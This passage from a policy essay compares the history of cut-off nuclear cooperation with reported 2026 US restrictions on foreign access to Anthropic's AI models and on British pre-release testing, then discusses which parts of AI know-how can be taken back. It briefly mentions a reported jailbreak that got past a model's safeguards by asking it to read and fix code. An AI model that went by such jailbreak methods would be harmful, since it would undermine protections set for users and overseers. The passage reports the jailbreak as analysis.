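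American analysts had suspected this much earlier. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a report by Union Carbide, a contractor for the commission, which judged that building a small secret centrifuge plant for a few weapons would not be too difficult. Union Carbide thought even a fairly undeveloped country could do it, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

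Kemp's cases show that countries can manage one hard step toward a bomb on their own, not that they can easily build one. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never made weapons. Kemp still sees a use for export controls against better centrifuges and other routes to fissile material. His argument does not apply to Britain in 1946 or China in 1960, which had to use much larger and more demanding plants because the simple centrifuge was not yet an option.

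If Kemp is right, the technology has become easier while many programs have become slower and less successful. One explanation, from political scientist Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), is that the quality of management matters more than access to technology. He argues that where state institutions are weak, leaders tend to interfere with their scientists, set unrealistic deadlines and reward loyalty over competence, and the programs drag on or collapse.

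Hymans and Kemp agree about Libya, and both would expect the effect of a supplier's withdrawal to vary by country. A state with capable engineers and managers could respond to the loss of a simple-centrifuge supplier by developing its own centrifuges, which Kemp finds took about two years on average, plus the time to build enough of them. Iraq is a harder case. From 1981 to 1991 it tried several enrichment methods and, according to Kroenig, failed repeatedly before settling on one. Yet Miller judges that it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the program. Kemp says only that Iraq's institutions may have held it back.

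## What could and could not be withdrawn in the nuclear cases

Suppliers could easily withhold what they had not yet handed over, but they found it hard to recover what they had already provided. This was true of Washington, Moscow and Paris, although they had shared very different things. In the table, "withdrawn" means help that a supplier refused or took back, "stayed" means what the recipient kept, and "replaced" means what the recipient found elsewhere or made for itself.

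| | Britain after 1946 | France after Montreal | China after 1959–60 | Israel after 1960 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future advice | Withdrawn, with a little restored in 1948. Replaced by British research | American advice on plutonium withdrawn during the war. Replaced by French research | Withdrawn. Replaced by Chinese designers' own work | Government advice on reprocessing withdrawn. Contractors' advice apparently stayed |
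| People | Stayed: British staff came home from Los Alamos | Stayed: four of the five scientists joined the French program | Soviet specialists withdrawn. Chinese trainees stayed | Stayed: French contractors apparently kept working |
| Documents | Withdrawn: records left at Los Alamos. Partly replaced by a manual written from memory | Partly stayed: Kowarski had notes from Canada | Many withdrawn, some stayed | Apparently stayed with the contractors |
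| Equipment | None supplied. Britain built its own plants | None supplied. France built its own reactors | Delivered equipment stayed. The rest withdrawn and partly replaced | Reactor stayed. Some deliveries for the reprocessing plant may have stopped |
| Materials | American fissile material withdrawn. Uranium ore from the Congo stayed until 1948 | Heavy water returned in 1946. France found its own uranium | Uranium gas withdrawn. Replaced by Chinese workshops | French uranium withdrawn about 1963. Replaced from Argentina |
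| Legal permission | Withdrawn in 1946, restored in 1958 | Secrecy undertakings, already broken in 1944 | Soviet promises withdrawn. China needed no permission to continue | French claim on the plutonium, useless against Argentine fuel |

Withholding documents worked best against Britain, whose scientists left their records at Los Alamos as they had agreed. The exception was Klaus Fuchs, who, according to MacKenzie, had removed written material from the laboratory. Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapon designers advising them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". But when two of those designers left in 1960, the Chinese could still read and use the shredded papers they left behind.

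Suppliers had the most leverage through materials, because a reactor or an enrichment plant can't run without uranium. That leverage lasted only until the recipient found another source, as Israel did in Argentina and China did at home. Britain, as a recipient, had leverage over its supplier because it had a claim on ore that the Americans needed, so Washington reopened part of the exchange in 1948.

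Legal permission mattered least. The McMahon Act stopped Americans from helping, but it gave nobody any power over engineers at Windscale.

### Three claims about recalling know-how

People who say that know-how cannot be recalled may mean that nobody can erase what others have learned, that people who know how to make a bomb can finish one, or that withdrawing help makes no difference. The evidence for each of these claims is very different.

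In all of these cases, people kept what they had learned after the supplier ended its cooperation. The British wrote their manual after the Americans had kept their files, and the Lanzhou technicians used two Soviet engineers' figures three years after the engineers had left. India still had chemists who could run a reprocessing plant after Canada ended its cooperation. Some programs did lose the use of what their people knew, but through their own choices. Hans Halban's colleagues helped keep him out of the French program for a decade, and China sent many of its physics graduates to the countryside.

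Knowledge was not always enough to build a bomb. Taiwan had a suitable reactor and some foreign training but never built a weapon. Libya had drawings of a weapon but could not make the material for one. Pakistan succeeded, but it needed several years to master the design that China reportedly gave it. One American official told reporters that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis, relying on news reports, thinks that the design and the enriched uranium China supplied with it, enough for two bombs, hardly sped Pakistan up, because its designers still had to learn how to build the weapon. The Chinese technicians who stayed at Pakistan's enrichment plant until it worked probably helped more.

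Withdrawing help usually made a difference. The cutoffs probably delayed the British bomb by about a year and the Chinese bomb by somewhat more. But Moscow's refusal to send the model bomb and the French withdrawal from Pakistan may not have delayed the recipients at all, because in both cases the help withheld was not the program's bottleneck.

### How know-how can be lost

Knowledge can't be erased from people, but people retire and die. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi used this to challenge the common view that the world can never be rid of the bomb. Explicit knowledge that has spread widely will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge is lost if nobody passes it on. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, a government that wanted the bomb back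 would have the drawings but would have to reinvent much of the rest. They called this "uninvention".

Their evidence came partly from the history of Los Alamos, which needed thousands of people for a task that its founders had thought a few physicists could do. They also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even their best computer programs only approximated an explosion, and that they relied on judgment acquired by working beside older designers and watching tests. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues for review. Manufacturing also required judgment. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers had to decide 150 to 200 times a month, for each type of weapon, whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Dennis adds that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into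 a creative weapon designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

The rest of the evidence came from countries that built the bomb later. Nearly all had little contact with people who had already built one, and all seem to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project, even those that began by copying. Yuli Khariton, who had Fuchs's description, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. In November 1944, British planners expected a postwar research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952, the program had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The British had also meant to copy the American plutonium bomb exactly, but they changed the design because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled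 weapon.

MacKenzie and Spinardi raised most of the objections themselves. The time comparison is weak because the later weapons programs differed in money and urgency. The designers they interviewed had an interest in saying that tests were essential, since many of them opposed a test ban. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered, and the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their software, did not claim that it was enough.

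A more serious difficulty is that most of the interviewees had worked only on advanced weapons, which leave less room for error than simple ones. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with fissile material could make a crude bomb from ordinary goods. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which stressed how many different skills such a group would need. Nobody is known to have tried, so the question remains open. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb also made the step faster than the Americans had, which counts against the argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that tacit knowledge probably matters less in that step.

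Some skills would also survive outside the weapons laboratories. People in the nuclear power industry learn to handle fissile materials and predict how they behave, and people in mining and conventional arms learn about explosives. Machines now do some of what once took skill. Iraq is the best test of how far bought equipment can replace experience, because inspectors examined and dismantled its program after the 1991 Gulf War. It had money, computers, a thorough collection of the published science and much Western equipment, but after about fifteen years it still had no bomb. Inspectors found that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although Israel's 1981 bombing of its French-supplied reactor had also removed what may have been its intended source of plutonium.

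There is less direct evidence that know-how decays. The closest comes from the voluntary American pause in testing that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Staff who lived through it recalled that people came to trust their calculations more, especially as some of the older designers left. When testing resumed, the laboratories discovered that they had badly underestimated how much ageing affected many of their weapons. So judgment can worsen within a few years, but a single test was enough to reveal the mistake.

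In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi called the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong". In their journal article, they claimed only that weapons would be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". The cautious version is better, but it depends on everyone stopping work, so it offers little help to a government that wants to recall know-how from a former partner. Britain and China kept working after their cutoffs. The British repeated the experiments whose results were in American files, and so learned at first hand what they would otherwise have read in a report. Tacit knowledge is slow to hand over, which helps a supplier that withdraws early. But once the recipient's own staff have it, it is the hardest kind to take back, because there are no files to lock up.

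### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore's experiment of the 1960s, in which young physicists designed a bomb from public sources, seems at first to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi. According to the National Security Archive, which published new records of the experiment in 2025, the laboratory gave the task in the spring of 1964 to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists were to produce a "credible" design for a weapon that would give a small country some weight in foreign affairs. They could use the laboratory's computers but no secret information.

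The organisers let Dobson and his colleagues communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could accidentally help them through a facial expression. Dobson's group finished a draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the committee staged an imaginary test in April 1967.

It is less certain that the design would have worked than its reputation suggests. Dobson remembered James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, telling him afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. But the historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the government blacked out every passage of the official report that would settle the matter. In the parts that survive, two Livermore reviewers wrote that the laboratory's calculations disagreed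 with two of the physicists' figures and that the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects the explosion would have been much smaller than Dobson believed, if there had been one at all, though he calls this a hunch.

The records released in 2025 weaken his doubts somewhat, because they show that people other than the designers believed in the design. Frank called the experiment a success when he introduced the secret briefings that the physicists later gave around the government, and a State Department notice described the design as "workable". However, the notice may only have repeated what Livermore told the department, and none of these records shows how large the explosion would have been.

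Even on a generous reading, the design exercise left out most of a bomb program. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had a plutonium industry, explosives plants and workshops. According to an appendix to their report, plutonium was the weapon's main expense, and a typical plant would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Nobody had to machine parts or find out why they cracked. The designers also chose the harder of the two wartime bomb types, partly because they found it more interesting, and the reviewers remarked that a real government might prefer quick results.

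Frank said the physicists came from the top quarter of new American doctorates in physics, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published research that the wartime scientists had lacked.

The experiment is good evidence that able physicists could work out the basic design by the mid-1960s, so a supplier gained little by withholding it. It did not test whether they could build the weapon, and nobody exploded a device to check the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi think that designing and building both depend on tacit knowledge. Frank seems to have agreed. In the same introduction, he recalled the common postwar belief that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper, and said that most technical people thought transferring understanding was much harder.

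### How a cutoff changes motives

A cutoff also affects how badly a government wants the bomb and how much its former partner can find out about its nuclear work, though both effects are harder to measure than a missing blueprint.

Both governments were certainly resentful, as Ernest Bevin's 1947 complaint and the code name of China's program show. But both had wanted a bomb before the cutoffs, Britain since 1941 and China since 1955. The cutoffs proved the advocates of independence right, which must have made it harder to argue for waiting. Nobody has shown, though, that either government would have given up without the cutoffs.

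In other cases the prospect of losing a partner had the opposite effect. South Korea gave up its program when Washington threatened the alliance and nuclear trade. Washington still had something South Korea wanted, whereas Moscow had little left to threaten China with after withdrawing its specialists and stopping its deliveries by the end of 1960. Aleksei Brezhnev of the Soviet embassy made a similar complaint about the refusal of 1959.

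A supplier that leaves can also no longer see how the work is going. Soviet engineers were inside the Lanzhou enrichment plant until July 1960 and knew better than any outsider how close it was to completion. American analysts, who had only photographs and captured documents, expected China to use plutonium first. France had a similar problem after 1960. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had helped arrange the Dimona deal, admitted that he did not know how the Israelis had continued with the reprocessing plant. A supplier that stays can see what its help is going towards and attach conditions, but its engineers would be helping to finish the bomb.

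The effect on motive can extend to countries outside the partnership. MacKenzie describes a feeling in France after the war that only a superpower could manage a nuclear program. Britain's test in 1952 undermined that belief, and the French government committed itself to a weapon two years later. China's test likewise showed other developing countries that they did not need to be highly industrialised to build the bomb. Washington and Moscow failed to stop Britain and China, which gave other countries reason to think they could succeed too.

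### What the programs that finished had in common

Four conditions come up repeatedly in the cases: how far the plants had been built, trained staff, access to uranium, and political will.

A country could build a bomb without having any plants when cooperation ended, but the state of its plants affected how long it took. China had one nearly complete when the Soviets left and tested a bomb four years later. Britain had none in 1946 and took six years. Taiwan had a reactor but did not complete a bomb.

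Trained staff were closer to being essential. Britain and France had scientists from the wartime project, and China had thousands of Soviet-trained engineers as well as physicists with Western doctorates, while Libya had almost nobody. The size of the staff mattered as well as its talent. The French weapon project employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those who produced the plutonium, and three times as many two years later.

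Every program that finished also had uranium its former partner could not cut off. China's program involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in prospecting for uranium and refining it.

Political will is the hardest condition to test, because it is easy to infer a government's determination from its success. Some evidence of it does not depend on the outcome. China kept funding its program through a famine, and France's returning scientists waited eight years for a government willing to consider a weapon. But Taiwan was determined enough to resume its work in secret and still gave up under American pressure in 1988.

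Dennis writes that a country will be difficult to stop if it makes the bomb a priority and has the resources, the time and a civilian nuclear power program, as North Korea did. But a nuclear power program can also make a country easier to stop. The United States had a way to stop South Korea and Taiwan because they needed American fuel for their power stations.

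## The American cutoffs of access to AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of the most capable American AI models. In September it asked AI companies not to show new models to British government testers until American officials had tested them. Both restrictions ended within weeks. They are the nearest recent equivalent to the nuclear cutoffs, although the allies who lost access had been using or testing the models, not building them.

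Most customers use such models over the internet, while the developer or a cloud company runs them on its servers. These customers never have a copy of the model, so the developer can cut them off at any moment.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a more powerful model, Mythos 5, to selected organisations. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter put both models under export controls, so Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to any location outside the United States or to foreign persons inside it.

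The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports". According to the law firm Steptoe, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, doubts that the rules cover a model running on American servers, because the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. The question was still unsettled a month later.

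The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's staff watched a demonstration and concluded that the demonstration revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Amazon researchers had reportedly discovered the method, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary about it.

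Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and it conceded that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since early in the year over limits on military use of its models, so some observers suspected the order was retaliation. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter opposing it. But no independent body had published a check of Amazon's claim, so outsiders could not tell how serious the flaw was.

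Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not quickly separate customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. According to the newsletter The State of AI, new requests went to one of them instead, while sessions already running failed.

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain losing tools they had built into their work. Key, in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, thought the disruption was minimal because Fable 5 had been out for only a few days. Key is probably right, since few organisations could have come to depend on a new model so quickly. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that away days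 later.

### Anthropic's foreign employees

The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Many of the company's employees were foreign nationals, according to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026). They most resemble the partners in a joint project, because some may have helped build the models they could no longer use.

The rule covered only some of the employees without American citizenship, although some early reports implied that it covered them all. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher at the company, was rumoured to be locked out, but according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, he was exempt because his green card made him a "US person". The rule therefore mainly barred staff on temporary visas or working abroad.

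It is less clear how Anthropic applied the rule inside the company. In its statement, the company promised to remove access for all users but did not explain how it would treat foreign engineers who worked on the models, or whether American staff could keep using them internally. NDTV, citing the New York Times, reported that nearly a week later many employees still had little idea why the government had acted.

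The order reportedly restricted access to the models but did not require Anthropic to dismiss anyone. The foreign staff kept their jobs and whatever they knew about how the models worked. The British scientists whom Los Alamos shut out of their own reports had been in a similar position.

### Britain's appeal and the return of access

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt Britain. An anonymous source close to President Donald Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance", and Britain did not get an exemption. European leaders also met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France that week, without a conclusive result.

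Anthropic negotiated on its own behalf, and its representatives met Commerce Department officials and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on 15 June. On 26 June the government let the company provide Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. His letter, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes, also ended the licence requirement for deemed exports, so the change covered the foreign employees.

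In return, according to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Rasser dates the return of public access to 30 June, but Anthropic promised in a post that day, reproduced by Willison (2026), to start restoring it "tomorrow". Fable 5 was available worldwide from 1 July. Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working out with the government which partners could have it.

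Britain got Fable 5 back when everyone else did, through a deal between the American government and Anthropic, an American company. Allied complaints may have helped in private, but Anthropic made the concessions that reopened access.

### The dispute over the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that the institute had tested both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*).

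The institute did not get to test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release. Anthropic announced that only a group of American organisations could use the model, and Bloomberg reported that the institute received no explanation. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

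The government did not use an export order this time, as far as the reports show. But Anthropic had good reason to take a request seriously three months after Lutnick's letter. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, observed after the June order that Washington can also order companies to provide what they offer voluntarily.

A senior American official said the request was meant to make US systems secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the official's further explanation, "Because they're American companies", and reports his claim that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that month. The official could still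 be right if American testers had seen that model first.

The institute therefore lost one publicly known early test and risked losing more. The British government played the matter down. The dispute was awkward for the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days before the Politico report and was promoting the institute as a leader in global AI safety.

Britain's appeal worked this time. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied against it. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would again test models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last,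 he said a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The reversal came too late for the institute to test Mythos 5.1 before its first release.

Britain was asking for much less in October than in June. Restoring early access for one friendly institute was a small concession for Washington, whereas an exemption in June would have weakened an order that rested on a supposed security flaw. The British institute is also much better funded than its American counterpart, which has about 30 staff. Rasser puts the American body's total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what the British spend. The American body has carried out more than 40 evaluations of its own, but American developers and officials can still learn from British tests. Britain therefore probably had some leverage, as it had in 1948 when Washington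 wanted its uranium ore.

### What the cutoffs took away

In June Anthropic cut off people's access to its models and did not have to retrieve anything. The Soviet Union and France never managed to withdraw as completely, because they had already delivered reactors and plants to China and Israel. Anthropic's cutoff was also much easier to undo, because the company could switch the models back on, while the Soviet engineers never returned to finish their work in China.

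But the order could not take back what people had already obtained. A programmer who had written software with Fable 5 kept the code, which would run without the model. Software that sent requests to Fable 5 as it ran, however, either failed or had to use another model. The difference resembles the one between a reactor already built and the fuel it needs to keep operating.

The AI Security Institute kept its test results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and its staff kept their testing skills. The minister told the Lords that the government had already worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies on the risks. In September the institute lost the chance to run future tests, and its earlier results were only a rough guide to a newer model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued in July that shutting out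 foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

The cutoffs differ from the McMahon Act in what the ally already knew, although in both cases Washington restricted a technology for security reasons and made no exception for its closest ally. Britain had helped develop the bomb before the 1946 act, and its scientists came home knowing how it worked. Using Fable 5 teaches people how to get good work out of it, but very little about how to train such a model. The institute's testers learn more, especially about where safeguards fail, but not what a country needs to know to build its own model.

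Britain therefore lost much less in 2026 than in 1946, but it would have had less to fall back on if the order had lasted. Only Congress could loosen the McMahon Act, whereas the executive branch imposed and lifted the June 2026 order by letter within 18 days. Allies can hope for a quicker reversal when the executive branch has this power, but they have less warning of the next cutoff. Rasser wants Congress to replace this system with a review agency whose emergency orders would expire unless officials justified them in writing.

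### British and European moves toward their own AI

Britain had begun spending on its own AI industry before June. The minister told the Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion, with £500 million going directly into British AI companies and £1.1 billion into hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chips. She did not define sovereignty as owning a leading model, but wanted Britain to gain bargaining power by controlling parts of the supply chain that other countries could not do without.

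Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, wanted the government to pay for a British model. He said the institute could lead a team to train one for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. A model that cheap would probably not match Mythos 5, but it could keep some services running if an American supplier withdrew. Companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK separately announced plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI mentions the plan in its analysis but questions whether such efforts will produce real independence.

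In July the House of Commons science committee concluded that the American restrictions had shown that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology. It called for a clear strategy on which capabilities Britain should own, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026). Two academics at the University of Surrey thought it all but impossible to build a British frontier model. They recommended running advanced models on local machines, to guard against a "foreign kill switch", and negotiating access guarantees between governments. Such guarantees would resemble the agreement that restored nuclear cooperation in 1958. But as the Quebec Agreement showed, Britain would need Congress to know about any such promise and support it.

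European officials drew similar conclusions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, called the June cutoff "another wake-up call" (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, though many of these must have started before the cutoff. The European Commission had also announced a package of measures to develop European AI tools and computing infrastructure. The EU's AI Act lets officials require access to general-purpose models for testing, a legal power that Britain lacks. According to RUSI's analysis, developers are wary of the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator.

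In his speech on 12 October, Narayan argued that Britain must develop more technology itself to have a greater say over AI. He also announced a task force to protect government systems and said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Britain had no frontier model of its own in June, so the pilots presumably relied on foreign ones.

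## Whether frontier AI know-how is easier to take back than nuclear know-how

The American cutoffs of 2026 stopped access to finished AI models but could not remove what people had learned by helping to build them. How much those people could use that knowledge elsewhere depends on which parts they take with them, how quickly those parts go out of date, and whether they can get enough computing power to train and run AI models.

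### The parts of the know-how

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, make up the finished model, and anyone with access can copy them as a file. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that the weights of LLaMA, a language model from the American company Meta, leaked in March 2023 and that other developers soon built many models from them. Someone with stolen weights can run the model without doing any research. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a stolen bomb, since a state with only a stolen design still had to make its own fissile material.

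Weights are less help in building the next model. For that, developers need what RAND, an American research organisation, calls algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole the method before its inventors published it would have gained no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

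An insight usually exists in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in a company's code, its internal documents and the memories of the people who devised it, so restricting access to one leaves the others available. Code is the hardest of these to memorize, because a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, argues that much of what researchers measure as better algorithms may really be better training data, which developers have filtered, commissioned or generated with other models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on this data. A departing employee can't memorise such large datasets but can remember how the company made them.

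Ideas are the easiest part to take away, and the most valuable ones are not necessarily the hardest to steal. The same essay describes a study in which two changes accounted for most of the efficiency that language models gained over an older design: the transformer, which is the architecture behind today's models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Both can be explained in a few sentences. Experts whom RAND consulted said that an idea like the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

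Engineering skill and judgement are mostly tacit. Many improvements that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so someone who has watched large training runs succeed and fail has a better sense of what to try next. Researchers call this sense taste, and they usually learn it from a more experienced colleague, much as weapon designers did.

| Part | How it leaves | Whether a supplier can withdraw it | How long it keeps its value |
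| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Someone copies a file | Yes, while nobody outside has a copy | The model keeps working, but rivals may match it within months |
| Code | Someone copies files | Future versions only | Perhaps a year or two |
| Training data | Someone copies a dataset or remembers how to make one | Future data only | Perhaps longer than most techniques |
| Research ideas | Conversation, memory, or guesses from a finished product | No | Weeks to years |
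| Engineering skill | Staff change jobs | Only by recalling the supplier's own staff | Years, with practice and compute |
| Judgement about what to try | Staff change jobs | Only by recalling the supplier's own staff | Probably longest, unless methods change completely |

RAND gives the range for ideas. The other entries in the last column are rougher inferences.

### Staff moves and trade secrets

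Leading AI researchers change employers often. In 2026, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Google lost two in a single month: Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and was reportedly rejoining OpenAI.

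General Groves had to worry about four Frenchmen in Canada, but far more people may hold the secrets of frontier AI. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. One recruit cannot bring everything, though, because companies divide up their information to some extent and research depends on teams that have worked together for a long time.

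American trade-secret law gives companies some protection. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it covers information that is valuable because it is not generally known, if the owner takes reasonable precautions to protect it. Stealing such information can be a federal crime. But the law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, which make up much of what a good researcher takes to a new job.

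Legal disputes over AI know-how tend to involve copied files. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes companies that accused departing staff of taking secrets in their last days, hiding the copying and going straight to a competitor. In early 2024 the US Attorney General announced the arrest of a Chinese national over the theft of AI code from Google. Copying leaves traces that a court can examine, but it is much harder to prove that someone used a remembered idea.

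In its suit against OpenAI, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job applicants. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, but Apple mainly makes devices, so the case may have little to do with training models.

AI may also weaken trade secret law, because the law does not protect information that others can easily work out. Lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* expect courts to decide soon how AI changes what counts as "readily ascertainable".

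A government could impose much stricter controls. RAND lists what a company would need to keep its insights from the most capable states, including on-site living quarters, limits on staff travel, searches when people leave the building and a ban on remote work. In 1945, Groves similarly wanted to confine the Frenchmen in Canada. RAND does not recommend these measures, and the experts it consulted disagreed about whether they would justify the lost productivity. Many would take years to set up, so a government could not introduce them in the week a partnership broke. The measures also would not restrict people who have already gone home.

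### Learning from a model's outputs

A customer can use a model's answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of an older language model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute used for the original. Distillation has no close nuclear equivalent, because a state that received finished bombs could not have used them to make more.

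A supplier can stop further distillation by withdrawing access to its model, but it cannot recover answers that customers have already collected. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead, because the new model learns from an existing one.

### What a supplier can still withhold

Someone who knows how to train a frontier model still needs the compute to do it. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, though they warn that this could change.

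Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much compute matters compared with know-how. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their statistical model separated the effect of compute from general progress in methods, each developer's advantage, and the peculiarities of individual models.

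At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start, while shared progress in methods contributed a factor of 7.5. Developers' own techniques mattered more for smaller models, where some companies used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

These figures suggest that a departing expert without chips could not reach the frontier, but they do not show that chips alone would be enough. Every model in the sample came from a team that already knew how to train one. Before 1991, Iraq bought much of its nuclear equipment but lacked skilled people, which suggests that money may not replace such a team. The study's compute figures are also based on each model's size and the quantity of its training data, so they probably miss much of the extra training behind reasoning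 models, which work through a problem before answering. Secret methods may matter more for that training.

The same idea can also be less useful to a developer with little compute. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing the older design with a transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a small training run and by a factor of 26 in one thirty times larger. Both runs were far smaller than commercial ones, so the pattern may not hold at full scale. If it does, people who move to a laboratory with less compute will benefit less from what they know.

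DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the usual counterexample. Its models rivalled leading American ones on several tests, and it reported spending $5.6 million on the compute for one final training run. But that figure excluded earlier experiments, and analysts put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million, so although DeepSeek used limited compute very well, it still needed a lot.

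A supplier can also withhold access to a finished model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, which gave a frontier model to a small group of large American firms while the provider's terms barred Chinese and Russian ones. Compared with the excluded firms, those with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software. This comparison shows the effect of never having access rather than the effect of losing it. It is unclear how long the gap will last once similar models spread.

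### How quickly the knowledge ages

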